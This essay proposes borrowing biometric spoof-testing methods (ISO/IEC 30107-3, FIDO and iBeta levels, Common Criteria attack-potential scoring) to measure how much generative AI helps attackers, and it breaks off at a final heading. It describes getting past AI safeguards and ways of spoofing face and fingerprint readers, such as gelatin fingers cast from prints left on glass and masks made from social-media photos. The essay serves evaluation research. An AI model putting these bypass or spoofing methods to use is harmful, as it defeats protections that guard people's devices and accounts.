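# Biometric spoof testing as a model for measuring how much generative AI helps attackers

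## What do spoof tests measure, and what is misuse uplift?

Biometric spoof testing measures how often fakes fool a fingerprint, face, iris or voice recognition system under laboratory conditions. Testers sort the fakes into classes, grade the effort behind them and report error rates for each class. Misuse uplift, a term from AI safety, is the gain in an attacker's success, speed or reach from using an AI model, compared with the same attacker without it. Governments and AI companies now run uplift studies in biology and cybersecurity, but in ways that make the studies hard to compare. Spoof testers have had to solve a similar problem, and they have an international standard for it. Could their classes, effort levels and error rates also organise misuse evaluations?

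### How a phone recognises its owner

When someone sets up face unlock on a phone, the camera takes a picture of their face and software extracts a set of features from it, often as a string of numbers. The phone stores these features as a template. Engineers call this process enrolment. Each time the person tries to unlock the phone, the camera takes a new picture, the software extracts its features, and the phone compares them with the template.

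Two pictures of the same face never give exactly the same numbers, so the comparison only estimates their similarity, and the phone unlocks when the estimate reaches a threshold. A lower threshold makes the phone more likely to accept the wrong person, as the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains in *Biometric recognition*. Raising the threshold locks the owner out more often. Unlocking a phone is an example of verification, which compares one face with one template. Identification compares a face with many entries in a database, such as a watchlist.

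Good biometric matchers rarely mistake one person for another. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's iPhone by looking at it at less than one in a million, and the phone requires a passcode after five failed attempts. But that figure applies to a stranger who shows his own face, and a thief would do better to hold up a photo of the owner.

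### Why the phone needs a second check

A photo of the owner closely resembles the owner, so an accurate matcher will find a strong match, and making the matcher more accurate won't prevent this. The phone needs a separate check on whether the face at the camera belongs to a live person.

Schuckers (2025), in *Liveness Detection and Robustness Against Fraud*, distinguishes two checks. One establishes whether the sample matches the stored reference, and the other whether it came from a live person or a fake. She quotes a line from 2001 saying that liveness matters in biometrics and secrecy doesn't. A password works because nobody else knows it, but a face is visible all day, and often on social media too, so its owner can't protect the phone by hiding it. Apple's phones also separate the two checks. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes neural networks for matching and an additional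 network, trained to spot spoofing, that defends against photos and masks. The camera also projects thousands of invisible dots to map the depth of the face, which a flat print doesn't have.

Specialists call the trick with the photo a presentation attack. The second edition of the standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023), defines it as a presentation to the capture device "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". The photo is the attack instrument. A silicone mask and a fingertip that its owner has deliberately scarred also count as instruments, because the definition covers altered human traits as well as manufactured objects. The definition excludes attacks that bypass the sensor, such as guessing the passcode or feeding a video directly into the phone's software. The standard also doesn't cover an assessment of the phone's overall security.

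The British consumer organisation Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022, and a printed photo of the owner unlocked 133 of them (64 per cent), according to Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*. The yearly share rose from 53 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2024, then fell to 63 per cent in 2025. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reported a similar result in July, when 92 of 133 phones still on sale failed. Speight attributes the failures to cheap systems that take a flat picture and so can't register depth, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Google's recent Pixel phones also take a flat picture and do far better thanks to their software.

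### What a spoof test measures

The Which? results give one verdict per phone, for one kind of fake. A fuller spoof test needs many fakes of each kind. Testers use a single recipe to make a set of fakes, called an instrument species, from different people's faces. They then measure the share that the spoof detector wrongly passes as genuine, which is the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER). They also measure how often the detector wrongly flags a genuine user, which is the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). Anyone choosing a detector has to weigh the two errors against each other, because passing fakes lets thieves in and flagging real faces annoys owners. If testers run the detector and the matcher together, they report the share of impostor attacks that the whole system accepts (IAPAR).

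These figures depend more on the particular test than ordinary accuracy figures do. To measure a matcher, testers recruit a representative sample of users, and adding more users should hardly change the result. Nobody can draw a representative sample of fakes, because attackers can always invent new ones, and the error rate for one set of fakes may not carry over to the next. A more experienced tester can also get a higher success rate out of the same recipe. ISO therefore says that testers should rate each species of fake separately. It cautions that an error rate above zero proves only that this kind of fake can succeed, and that another laboratory may not reproduce the number. For a security evaluation, ISO considers it reasonable to assume that the attacker always brings the best possible fake, and then to ask how much expertise and effort a fake of that quality takes, which is called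 its attack potential.

A spoof test measures how well one detector performs against a particular set of fakes used by a particular tester, not the general probability that the phone will withstand an attack.

What counts as success also depends on what the attacker wants. The person holding up the photo is an impostor, who wants the phone to take him for its owner. A concealer wants the system not to recognise him. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) gives the examples of an impostor who breaks into another person's bank account and a concealer who wants to enter a casino unrecognised. ISO mentions a concealer who is being forced to unlock a device and might cover part of her face so that the phone rejects her. Rejection is a failure for the impostor but a success for the concealer, so a test that pooled the two would add successes to failures.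 The FATE evaluation ran 82 prototype detectors from 45 developers and scored the two goals separately. Accuracy varied widely with the goal, the algorithm and the type of fake.

### Frontier models and their safeguards

A generative AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images, sound or computer code. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* describes general-purpose models as able to do this across a wide range of tasks. "Frontier" models are the most capable of these at any given time. These frontier models write working software and complete complex tasks at the level of specialists. Their abilities could also help someone break into a network or grow a dangerous virus.

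Developers therefore use several kinds of safeguards. Refusal training makes a model decline certain requests. Separate programs called classifiers screen the model's inputs and outputs. Staff monitor accounts for signs of abuse, and access rules limit some capabilities to vetted users. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers combine safeguards during training, at deployment and afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the report's 2026 edition, notes that these safeguards still have significant limitations, above all for open-weight models. Anyone can download those models and run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor their use.

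A model's safeguards resemble a spoof detector in that both have to stop some people while letting others through, and both make mistakes in each direction. The resemblance weakens once an attacker gets past them, because a thief who beats face unlock has the contents of the phone, while a user who beats a model's safeguards has some text or code and still has to carry out the attack. That output may help a great deal or hardly at all.

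### Uplift is a comparison

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the extra capacity for harm that a person gains from a frontier model, beyond what ordinary tools such as search engines already allow. If a model explains to a user how to exploit a flaw in an old web server, and the user would have found the same instructions with a search engine in ten minutes, the uplift is the ten minutes saved, however alarming the transcript looks. The paper criticizes red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, because it tends to stop once the output appears, and the reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do without the model.

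To get that baseline, researchers give the same tasks to a group without access to the model. People in this baseline arm should keep their search engines and documentation, since taking those away would make the model look more helpful than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a run in which the model does the tasks alone, to reveal cases where the person merely passes on the model's answer.

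Random assignment guards against abler people ending up in the group with the model. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. Paskov and colleagues concede that "uplift" is a misnomer, because some trials find that people with AI do no better. The baseline is also hard to keep constant, because AI tools are now so common in everyday work that it is difficult to keep a group of people from using them.

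There is more than one way to write the comparison down. Take some invented numbers: 10 out of 100 people complete a task without the model, and 15 out of another 100 complete it with the model. The difference is 5 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio,

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI),

which here comes to 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That seems right for a task that is truly out of reach without AI. In a small trial, however, a single lucky participant could raise the flag, and half of the studies in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had about 110 participants or fewer.

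### Could one organise the other?

People who run these studies are asking for more structure. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled attackers with hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 157 participants, half of them without AI, and recommends that researchers standardise uplift benchmarks for offensive cyber operations. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed standard task libraries and shared conventions for baselines. Vaccaro and colleagues add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised to watch for meaningful help to attackers, but they test for it with different tasks, criteria and reporting practices, so nobody can compare the results.

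Spoof testing looks like a promising source of methods for measuring misuse uplift because its practitioners also face inventive opponents and results that depend on the tester's skill. They therefore report on each kind of attack separately, along with the effort it takes. Expectations should still be modest, because ISO itself acknowledges that laboratories may fail to reproduce each other's error rates.

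One web search and one preprint search turned up no proposal to use biometric spoof testing as a model for measuring misuse uplift, though that is thin evidence that none exists. The closest results concern defences. *FD-MAD* (2026) applies APCER and BPCER to morphs, which are images that blend two people's faces, so it stays within biometrics. The 2026 deepfake challenge in the *GenAI* programme of NIST, the US standards agency, evaluates systems that detect deepfakes but does not measure how much a model helps people make them.

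The pairings in the table are therefore a proposal to be tested, and none of the works named above makes them.

| Spoof testing | With the phone | Candidate counterpart in a misuse evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Item under test | The phone's face unlock | A model together with its safeguards |
| Presentation attack | Holding up a photo of the owner | One attempt at a harmful task with the model's help |
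| Instrument species | Photos of different owners, all printed the same way | Attempts that use one method on different targets |
| Effort level (a band of attack potential) | What it takes to make a photo, as against a mask | The skill, time and money an attacker still needs with the model |
| Impostor | A thief with the owner's photo | A user who poses as a vetted researcher |
| Concealer | An owner who hides her own face | A banned user who returns under a new name |
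| APCER | Share of such photos that the detector passes as live | Share of harmful requests of one kind that the safeguards let through |
| BPCER | Share of genuine faces that the detector flags | Share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block |
| IAPAR | Share of such photos that unlock the phone | Share of attempts by one method that complete the harmful task |
| No direct equivalent | A stranger showing his own face | The baseline arm |

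Two of these pairings look strained. In a spoof test, the phone is the target of the attack. A model is a target only while someone is trying to get past its safeguards. After that, it is a tool the attacker uses, closer to the printer that produced the photo than to the phone. An uplift study mostly examines the model as a tool.

The baseline arm also has only a loose counterpart in spoof testing. Spoof testers check whether a photo unlocks the phone, and they don't need to measure how a thief would do without it. The closest equivalent is the chance that a stranger's own face unlocks the phone, which is below one in a million for Apple's phones. That chance is so low that almost any success with a photo can be attributed to the photo. But people who attempt a hacking task with a search engine sometimes succeed, so a success rate measured only among people with the model would include successes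 they could have had without it.

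## How do testers choose and classify the fakes?

The table at the end of the previous section paired an instrument species with attempts that use one method on different targets. That pairing is useful only if testers can tell whether two attempts use the same method. This can be hard with gelatin fingerprints, for example, because a small change to the recipe can make a noticeably different fake.

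### From one gelatin finger to an attack type

Suppose a tester wants to unlock Anna's phone with a copy of her index finger. He photographs a fingerprint she left on a glass, prints the image on a transparency to make a mould, and pours gelatin over it. Once the gelatin sets, he peels it off and has one attack instrument.

The standard for spoof tests, ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), groups fakes in two ways. Ten copies of Anna's finger made by the same method are a series. Copies of 15 different people's fingers made by that method are a species. The tester uses a series to check how consistent his work is. If seven of Anna's copies unlock the phone and three don't, her ridge pattern can't be the reason, so he looks at the casting or at how he pressed the copies down. He uses a species to check whether the method works on people in general, although those results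 also vary with the people.

An attack type includes the species as well as the attacker's goal (impostor or concealer), the degree of supervision and the way the attacker interacts with the sensor. A thief who presses a gelatin finger onto a stolen phone at home can try twenty angles, while a traveller who uses the same finger at a border gate has a guard watching him. These are different attack types, and a success rate measured on a quiet laboratory bench is a better guide to the thief's chances than to the traveller's.

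The definition of a species depends on "a common production method", which leaves room for judgement. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules that an industry group called the FIDO Alliance uses to certify biometric products, defines species narrowly. Two gelatin recipes count as two species, as do versions of the same gelatin with and without a graphite coating, which makes the fake conduct electricity better. "Gelatin fingerprints" therefore include many species. For printed fakes, each make and model of printer counts as a separate species.

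### How a laboratory picks 14 species

Accredited laboratories test products for FIDO Alliance certification. For each product, the laboratory picks six types of fake, called species, from Level A and eight from Level B. A layperson can make a Level A fake in a day, while a Level B fake takes more skill or up to a week. For a fingerprint reader, a print on paper from an inkjet printer is Level A, and a gelatin cast is Level B. The laboratory doesn't have to test the most elaborate fakes, such as model fingers that sweat.

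Four of the eight Level B species must suit the product's technology, so the laboratory needs access to the product before it chooses them. For example, some face recognition systems use a near-infrared camera, and a face shown on most phone screens may not produce a usable image on such a camera. A laboratory that attacked such a system with photos on several phones could use up several species and learn very little. Printed photos might work better, but how well they reflect infrared light depends partly on the printer.

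FIDO's staff approve the selection and try to keep the species roughly equivalent across laboratories. Each laboratory sends its recipes and materials lists to the vendor well before the test.

Next, the laboratory recruits 15 adults across three age bands and enrols them on the product. It collects their traits as the recipe requires. For example, if the recipe assumes that a thief has found a fingerprint on a glass, the volunteer leaves a print on a surface. FIDO excludes moulds made by pressing a volunteer's finger into silicone, though it may add them if such attacks start to matter for its products.

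The laboratory makes one instrument of each of the 14 species for each of the 15 people, or 210 instruments in all. It presents each instrument ten times, which gives 150 presentations per species and 2,100 in the whole test. In 2021 FIDO cut the number of people from 25 to 15 and raised the number of Level B species from six to eight. The test now covers more species, but with fewer people it measures each one less precisely, because ten presentations of one gelatin finger are not ten independent trials. If the cast of Anna's finger is unusually good, it may succeed all ten times.

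### Why a bad fake tells the tester nothing

Suppose the gelatin has trapped air bubbles, Anna's ridges have come out blurred, and the fingerprint reader rejects the fake. Its spoof detector may have recognised the gelatin, or the image may have been so poor that a reader without a detector would have rejected it too. The tester can't tell which happened from the rejection alone, so a batch of badly made fakes will make a weak detector look strong.

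FIDO's scoring makes this worse. Some products respond to a suspected fake by failing to capture an image, so the FIDO Alliance counts a failed capture in the product's favour. A gelatin finger that is too dry to register therefore counts the same as one the detector catches.

To guard against this, the laboratory has to check that each instrument or batch is valid, meaning that it carries the person's trait, was properly prepared and performs as expected. One way to check is to try the instrument on a reference reader that resembles the product but has no spoof detector, and look at the image. The laboratory must also check the quality of every instrument before using it. It can compute a standard quality score for the fingerprint image, or see whether the instrument matches the person it copies on another system with no detector or with the detector switched off. If Anna's gelatin finger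 matches Anna there and then fails on the product, the detector is a much more likely explanation for the failure. If an instrument degrades during the test, the laboratory should make a new one.

These checks set a minimum quality for the fakes, which may not be very high. A fake that works on one reader may work less well on the product's sensor, and the laboratory itself judges whether the reader and sensor are similar enough. A match on an unprotected reader also doesn't show that the fake is the best the recipe can produce, although ISO/IEC says a security evaluation should assume that the attacker can make one that good.

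The FIDO Alliance also lets a laboratory stop after three instruments and record a success rate of zero if the product doesn't react to a material at all. If that material was gelatin, adding a little graphite might have changed the outcome. But gelatin with graphite is a separate species, so it is included in the results only if the laboratory picked it.

### Tens of thousands of recipes

Fourteen species cover a small fraction of the possible range. According to ISO/IEC, a fake finger's age, thickness, moisture and temperature can all strongly affect a detector's output, as can the proportions of the mixture and the way someone made it. By varying these, a tester could easily define tens of thousands of species from existing materials. A proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations. At FIDO's rate of 150 presentations per species, 10,000 species would take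 1.5 million presentations.

Even the error rates from that enormous test would not apply to the next set of new materials, which is why ISO/IEC doubts that any set of species can be representative.

This warning is theoretical, but researchers can measure how much error rates change when a new kind of fake appears. They train a detector on every kind of fake in a collection except one, then test it on the kind they left out. They repeat this until they have left out each kind once.

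### What happens when the fake is new

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CPG-PAD*, did this for faces, using a collection of 14 kinds of fake, including masks, make-up, printed photos and partial coverings of the face. Their detector's average error on the kind it hadn't been trained on was only 1.02 per cent, measured as the mean of the share of fakes it missed and the share of genuine faces it flagged.

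The results for each kind of fake look different. Zhang and colleagues also set the threshold so that only 1 per cent of the unseen fakes got through, then measured the percentage of genuine faces that the detector flagged. The table gives this percentage for their detector and three others, both averaged over all 14 kinds and for three individual kinds.

| Detector | Average of 14 kinds | Paper glasses | Cosmetic make-up | "Funny eye" covering |
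|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline for the collection | 43.34 | 96.00 | 60.80 | 91.10 |
| ViT-B/16, an image model | 13.90 | 1.93 | 26.25 | 50.19 |
| CLIP, an image model trained with captions | 11.08 | 0.77 | 61.69 | 63.98 |
| CPG-PAD | 6.65 | 0.38 | 22.61 | 57.47 |

For 11 of the 14 kinds of fake, CPG-PAD flags fewer than 2 per cent of genuine faces. For the "funny eye" covering, it flags more than half and does worse than the simpler ViT-B/16. Better detectors have greatly reduced the average error but have not fixed this case. Paper glasses were the worst case for the earlier baseline but are easy for the newer detectors, so a list of fakes that exposes one product may miss the flaw in another. This is a good reason for FIDO's four tailored species.

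Even these figures may overstate how well the detectors work. A vendor can't set a threshold that lets through exactly 1 per cent of an unfamiliar type of fake without knowing how the detector scores that type. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their average error, for which they set the threshold on the test data. The figures measure how well a detector could separate new fakes from real faces with an ideal threshold, which a vendor can't count on having.

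Detection is much worse for irises. In *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models for Open Set*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) sorted 81,024 infrared images into genuine eyes and four other categories: patterned contact lenses, paper prints, synthetic irises and diseased eyes. They held out one category at a time and tested five general-purpose image models. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes as often as it flags genuine eyes. A rate of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The rates ranged from about 31 to 52 per cent, and all five models were at about 50 per cent for patterned lenses.

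The same models often performed better when the researchers instead held out a whole dataset, with different people and often different cameras but mostly familiar kinds of fake. The best equal error rate was 1.79 per cent, although every model stayed near 50 per cent on one dataset of synthetic irises. Anand and colleagues also found that extra training on the known fakes could make results worse. It raised one model's error rate on synthetic irises from 35 to 50 per cent, perhaps because the model had memorised the known fakes and become worse at detecting others.

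This study probably overstates the problem for commercial products, since it tested general-purpose models rather than dedicated iris detectors. One of its categories, diseased eyes, isn't an attack. Each category is also far broader than a species in FIDO's sense, so leaving out all patterned lenses, for example, is a harsher test than leaving out one brand.

*SpectraIrisPAD* (2025) gives an idea of how much the breadth of the categories matters. It reverses the design by training on one kind of fake and testing on all the others. Six of its eight kinds are colours of patterned lens, such as Gemstone Green and Pure Hazel. A detector trained only on Gemstone Green had an average equal error rate of 15.14 per cent on the rest, with a spread of 15.36 points. That is far better than guessing, perhaps partly because five of the seven "unseen" fakes were lenses too. The detector was also built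 for the job and used several wavelengths of light, so the comparison with Anand and colleagues is only suggestive. The spread was about as large as the average, which again suggests that some new fakes were easy to detect and others hard.

The same question of what counts as new arises in fingerprint studies. In *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, Fei, Huang and colleagues (2026) used data from two public competitions. They write that no material appears in both the training and test sets. In the 2019 data, one reader's training set has gelatin, latex, wood glue and a rubber called Ecoflex, while its test set has two mixtures and liquid Ecoflex. Whether liquid Ecoflex counts as a new material is debatable. With the threshold set to let through 1 per cent of fakes, the detector flagged 6.86 per cent of genuine prints on that reader as fake.

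In the 2021 data, the test fakes for one reader were made from the same two materials in two versions that differed only in how the makers obtained the print. The finger's owner helped make the copy for the first version, while the makers of the second worked from a print left on a phone screen. At the same 1 per cent setting, Fei and colleagues had to flag 3.24 per cent of genuine prints to catch the first version and 30.73 per cent to catch the second. A laboratory that classified its fakes by material alone would have averaged the two results together and missed this ninefold difference. ISO/IEC's definition puts the two versions in separate classes because it refers to the production method.

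### Doing without a list

If no list of fakes is ever complete, a detector could perhaps do without one. In *Diff-IrisPAD*, Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on genuine irises. It learns to restore blurred or noisy images of real eyes, and it treats any image it restores badly as a fake. The researchers also used only genuine eyes to set the threshold, which should flag about 10 per cent of them as fake. All 50,612 fakes in the test, of eight kinds, were therefore new to the detector.

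The detector's two error rates averaged 30.52 per cent. If it flagged about 10 per cent of genuine eyes in the test, as intended, then it missed roughly half of the fakes. It did better than other detectors of a similar design but is not accurate enough for border control. However, Sharma and colleagues chose their threshold without knowing what attack was coming, as a vendor must, so their result is more realistic than many lower error rates.

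All these experiments use stored images, which ISO/IEC cautions can be a poor substitute for the actual product. Real products often have extra sensors, and even a slight change to the hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. The percentages above are therefore not estimates for any particular phone. They do show that the problem ISO/IEC warns about occurs in practice, and that performance on known fakes is a weak guide to performance on new ones.

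### What 14 species can establish

A short list is still good for catching products that fail against easy attacks. The printed photo that fooled most of the phones in the Which? tests is among the first things a laboratory would try. A product that fails against one species has a real weakness, regardless of how it performs against the other 13.

A clean result is harder to interpret. For example, if one recipe in twenty could beat a certain fingerprint reader, a laboratory that drew 14 recipes at random would miss every dangerous one about half the time (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), while an attacker needs to find only one. In practice, laboratories choose recipes they know and adapt some of them to the product, which probably finds weaknesses faster than random selection would. But because the selection isn't random, nobody can turn a clean result into a probability that the next recipe will fail.

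Tailored species are more likely to expose a product's particular flaw, but if two products are each tested with four species of their own, the tests aren't quite the same. Sending the recipes to the vendor in advance lets it reproduce and repair a failure, but the vendor could also use the time to train its detector on them. The test would then measure performance on familiar fakes, which detectors handle best.

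The list of fakes also goes out of date. The FIDO Alliance has had to extend its own list, for instance by adding deepfake videos in 2023, so products that passed before then were tested against an older set of fakes.

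## How do testers grade the effort behind an attack?

The FIDO Alliance puts printed photos at Level A and gelatin fingers at Level B because a gelatin finger takes more effort to make. Its levels are a simplified version of a points system in Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022). Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards, and the CEM is its handbook for evaluators. An evaluator gives points to each thing an attack requires and adds them up. The total measures the attack potential, and a high total means few people could carry out the attack.

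### Five factors and their points

Elapsed time runs from the first search for a weakness to the finished attack. Expertise means general skill. A layman has no particular skill, a proficient person is familiar with how this type of product behaves, and an expert knows the underlying techniques well enough to devise new attacks. Knowledge of the product means information about this one product, which may be public or known only to a few of the developer's staff. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies he must try. Equipment ranges from programs that anyone can download to custom-built machines.

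In the 2022 edition, the points are:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month; each further month raises the score, to 7, 10, 13, 15 and then 17 at half a year; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
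| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is beyond High. If the attacker can't get enough access, for instance because guards would find him before he finished, the evaluator treats the attack as impossible and doesn't score it.

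Suppose a thief wants to unlock Anna's phone with a silicone mask of her face. Making the mask takes three weeks (4 points), an expert (6) and specialised equipment (4). Everything he needs to know about the phone is public (0), and he needs the phone for less than a day (1). The total is 15, which is rated Moderate. The inputs in this and the other worked examples below are invented, and a real evaluator might choose different ones.

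The score matters only if the attack works. A developer claims that the product resists attackers up to a certain band, and the evaluator looks for a successful attack within that range. If the mask unlocks Anna's phone, the developer can't claim that the phone resists Moderate attackers, but may still claim that it resists Enhanced-Basic ones. The lowest-scoring successful attack sets the limit, no matter how many higher-scoring attacks fail.

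The definition of attack potential includes motivation, but the table has no row for it. Common Criteria treats motivation as a reason an attacker might acquire skill or equipment, and says it is hard to turn into a probability of attack. The mask attack's score of 15 therefore describes how difficult the attack is without estimating how many thieves will try it.

### Access to the victim's face

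The five factors leave out the copy of the victim's trait that every impostor needs. BEAT, a European research project, added this as a sixth factor. The EU funded the project from 2012 to 2016 (Idiap, *BEAT*). Led by the research institute Idiap, it aimed partly to write standardisation documents for Common Criteria evaluations of biometric systems (Idiap, *Biometrics Evaluation and Testing*). ISO/IEC (2020) later published a standard, 19989-3, that connects those evaluations with spoof tests and includes example calculations of attack potential.

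BEAT graded access to the trait as immediate, easy, moderate or difficult. *European requirements for biometric products* (2024), a working draft from the European standards body CEN, assigns points to such grades. An attacker who can find a photo of a face or a recording of a voice online gets 0 points. If he has to capture the trait several times, probably in direct contact with the victim, he gets 4. If he needs special equipment and the victim's full cooperation, he gets 8. The draft scores two phases of an attack separately, so this factor can contribute up to 16 points.

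The score depends on the victim as well as the product. A good silicone mask requires pictures from several angles, which are easy to find for a film actor and much harder to find for someone who avoids cameras. An evaluator has to assume a typical victim, so the score may be too high for some victims and too low for others.

CEN also adds points if a guard or trained operator watches the sensor, as one might at a border gate.

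### Finding an attack and repeating it

The first person to make a working mask may spend weeks on failed moulds, but the next person can follow the recipe. The 2022 Common Criteria handbook gives the whole attack one score, while smartcard evaluators split the attack into two phases. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains how.

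The first phase, identification, covers creating the attack and showing that it works. It ends with a script that describes each step. In the second phase, exploitation, a different attacker follows the script against another copy of the product. Evaluators score both phases and add the results. The same requirement can earn different points in each phase. For example, an attack that takes several hours gets 1 point in identification and 3 in exploitation.

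CEN's draft applies the same split to biometrics. Using its points, the mask attack might score as follows:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 working days: 6 | 5 working days: 6 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Skilled: 2 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 2 | Specialised: 4 |
| Access to the face | Not needed, since the maker practises on his own: 0 | Moderate: 4 |
| Other factors | 0 | 0 |
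| Total | 13 | 16 |

The sum is 29, the top of CEN's Enhanced Basic band (20 to 29). CEN's bands are wider than those in the Common Criteria handbook because there are two phases to add. The table leaves out replicability, a factor whose points CEN had not settled.

If the maker publishes the recipe, it mainly affects the identification score, because the next attacker no longer has to invent anything. Testers already assume, when scoring exploitation, that the thief has the instructions. ENISA calls this assumption the worst case and notes that it isn't always true, since rival criminal organisations may not share their methods.

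Under ENISA's guidance, when evaluators go on to use a new type of attack against other products, the certification body sets a date after which they stop awarding points for the time and expertise that went into developing it. If CEN's evaluators applied that rule to the mask, identification would drop from 13 points to 2 and the total from 29 to 18, which is only Basic. A thief who already had the recipe would face the same 16 points of work before and after publication, but many more people would have the recipe afterward.

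How much a publication helps an attacker depends on how detailed it is. Under ENISA's definitions, only an expert can carry out an attack from a newly published research paper. A proficient attacker needs a procedure that someone has already worked out, with any adjustments described in detail. A paper on silicone masks might therefore not lower the required expertise until someone, or perhaps an AI model, turns it into step-by-step instructions. Even when an attack is fully documented, ENISA allows evaluators to rate it as requiring an expert if it is very complex to carry out.

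### FIDO's three levels

The FIDO Alliance starts from BEAT's six factors and removes two. Anyone can buy the phone and practise on it, so knowledge of the product is always public and access to it is always easy. FIDO also doesn't score identification and exploitation separately. It sorts attacks into three levels by the remaining four factors:

| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Access to the trait | Face example |
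|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | Standard | Immediate or easy | Printed photo from social media |
| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Moderate | Paper mask |
| C | More than a week | One or more experts | Specialised or bespoke | Difficult | Silicone mask |

An attack belongs to a higher level if at least one factor reaches that level. For example, playing a video of Anna to her phone takes no more skill than showing it a photo, but FIDO puts the video at Level B because a thief is less likely to have one. For fingerprints, turning a flat image into a mould raises the attack from Level A to Level B.

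Assigning a letter is much quicker than adding points, and it suits a programme that tests many similar consumer products. But the letter doesn't show which factor put the attack at that level. For example, Level C covers both a mask that takes an unskilled person eight days and one that takes a team of experts two months with specially built equipment.

### iBeta's levels

Many vendors say their products have passed "Level 1" or "Level 2". ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for spoof tests, defines attack potential but no levels. *PAD Testing* (2022), a guide by the American testing laboratory iBeta, presents Levels 1 and 2 as part of the ISO standard, although its question-and-answer section says that ISO sets no limits for certification.

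At Level 1, iBeta simulates attackers with a layman's skills and spends up to $30 on materials for each species of fake. Typical fakes for face recognition are photographs, paper masks and short videos on a phone or laptop screen. At Level 2, the simulated attackers have more knowledge and can get specialised materials, and the limit rises to $300. Typical fakes are silicone, latex or resin masks and animations made with 3D software. A product must pass Level 1 before iBeta tests it at Level 2.

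iBeta's guide sets no limit on the time an attacker may spend on a fake. It gives the length of the whole test project, which is four to six weeks for Level 1 and six to eight for Level 2. These figures tell a vendor how long to wait for a result, and shouldn't be read as a measure of the attacker's effort.

A limit on the cost of materials is easier to check than a judgement of skill, because the laboratory can add up its receipts. But the limit leaves out labour, so an expert might spend three weeks shaping a mask from $200 of silicone and the mask would still fall within Level 2.

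iBeta describes its Level 2 fakes as similar to FIDO's Level B and gives latex masks as an example. The FIDO Alliance's own list doesn't support this. It has paper masks at Level B and puts masks made of specialised materials, such as silicone, at Level C, which its laboratories don't have to test. Paper masks are at the lower of iBeta's two levels and the higher of the two that FIDO tests. A buyer who treats "Level 2" and "Level B" as equivalent would misjudge which masks the laboratory had tried.

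### When only the expertise falls

Common Criteria adds up the factors, while FIDO grades an attack by its most demanding one. The difference matters when an attack becomes easier in only one respect. Suppose a company starts selling a kit that lets an unskilled person make the silicone mask. The work still takes three weeks and specialised equipment, and nothing else changes.

By comparison, a proficient person can cut and fold a paper mask in an afternoon, using a good photo from Anna's social media page. Then someone publishes a template that a layman can follow. The table shows the scores for both attacks before and after the change.

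| | Silicone mask, expert | Silicone mask, layman | Paper mask, proficient | Paper mask, layman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Common Criteria total | 15 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Common Criteria band | Moderate | Basic | Basic | Basic |
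| FIDO level | C | C | B | A |

The kit lowers the silicone mask's Common Criteria rating by two bands. A phone that the mask fools could previously claim resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers, but now it fails at every level. The mask stays at FIDO level C because three weeks of work is enough to keep it there.

With the paper mask it is the other way round. The total falls by 3 points but stays within Basic, while FIDO's level drops from B to A because expertise was the only factor holding it up. (FIDO's printed list has paper masks at Level B by name, so in practice the level would change only when FIDO revised the list.)

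Neither rule is always more sensitive. The Common Criteria total changes whenever a factor's points do, but a reader who sees only the band will miss changes that don't cross a boundary. FIDO's level drops only if the factor that fell had been more demanding than all the others. An evaluator who wants to know how a new tool has changed an attack should compare the factors one by one.

### Who decides the points?

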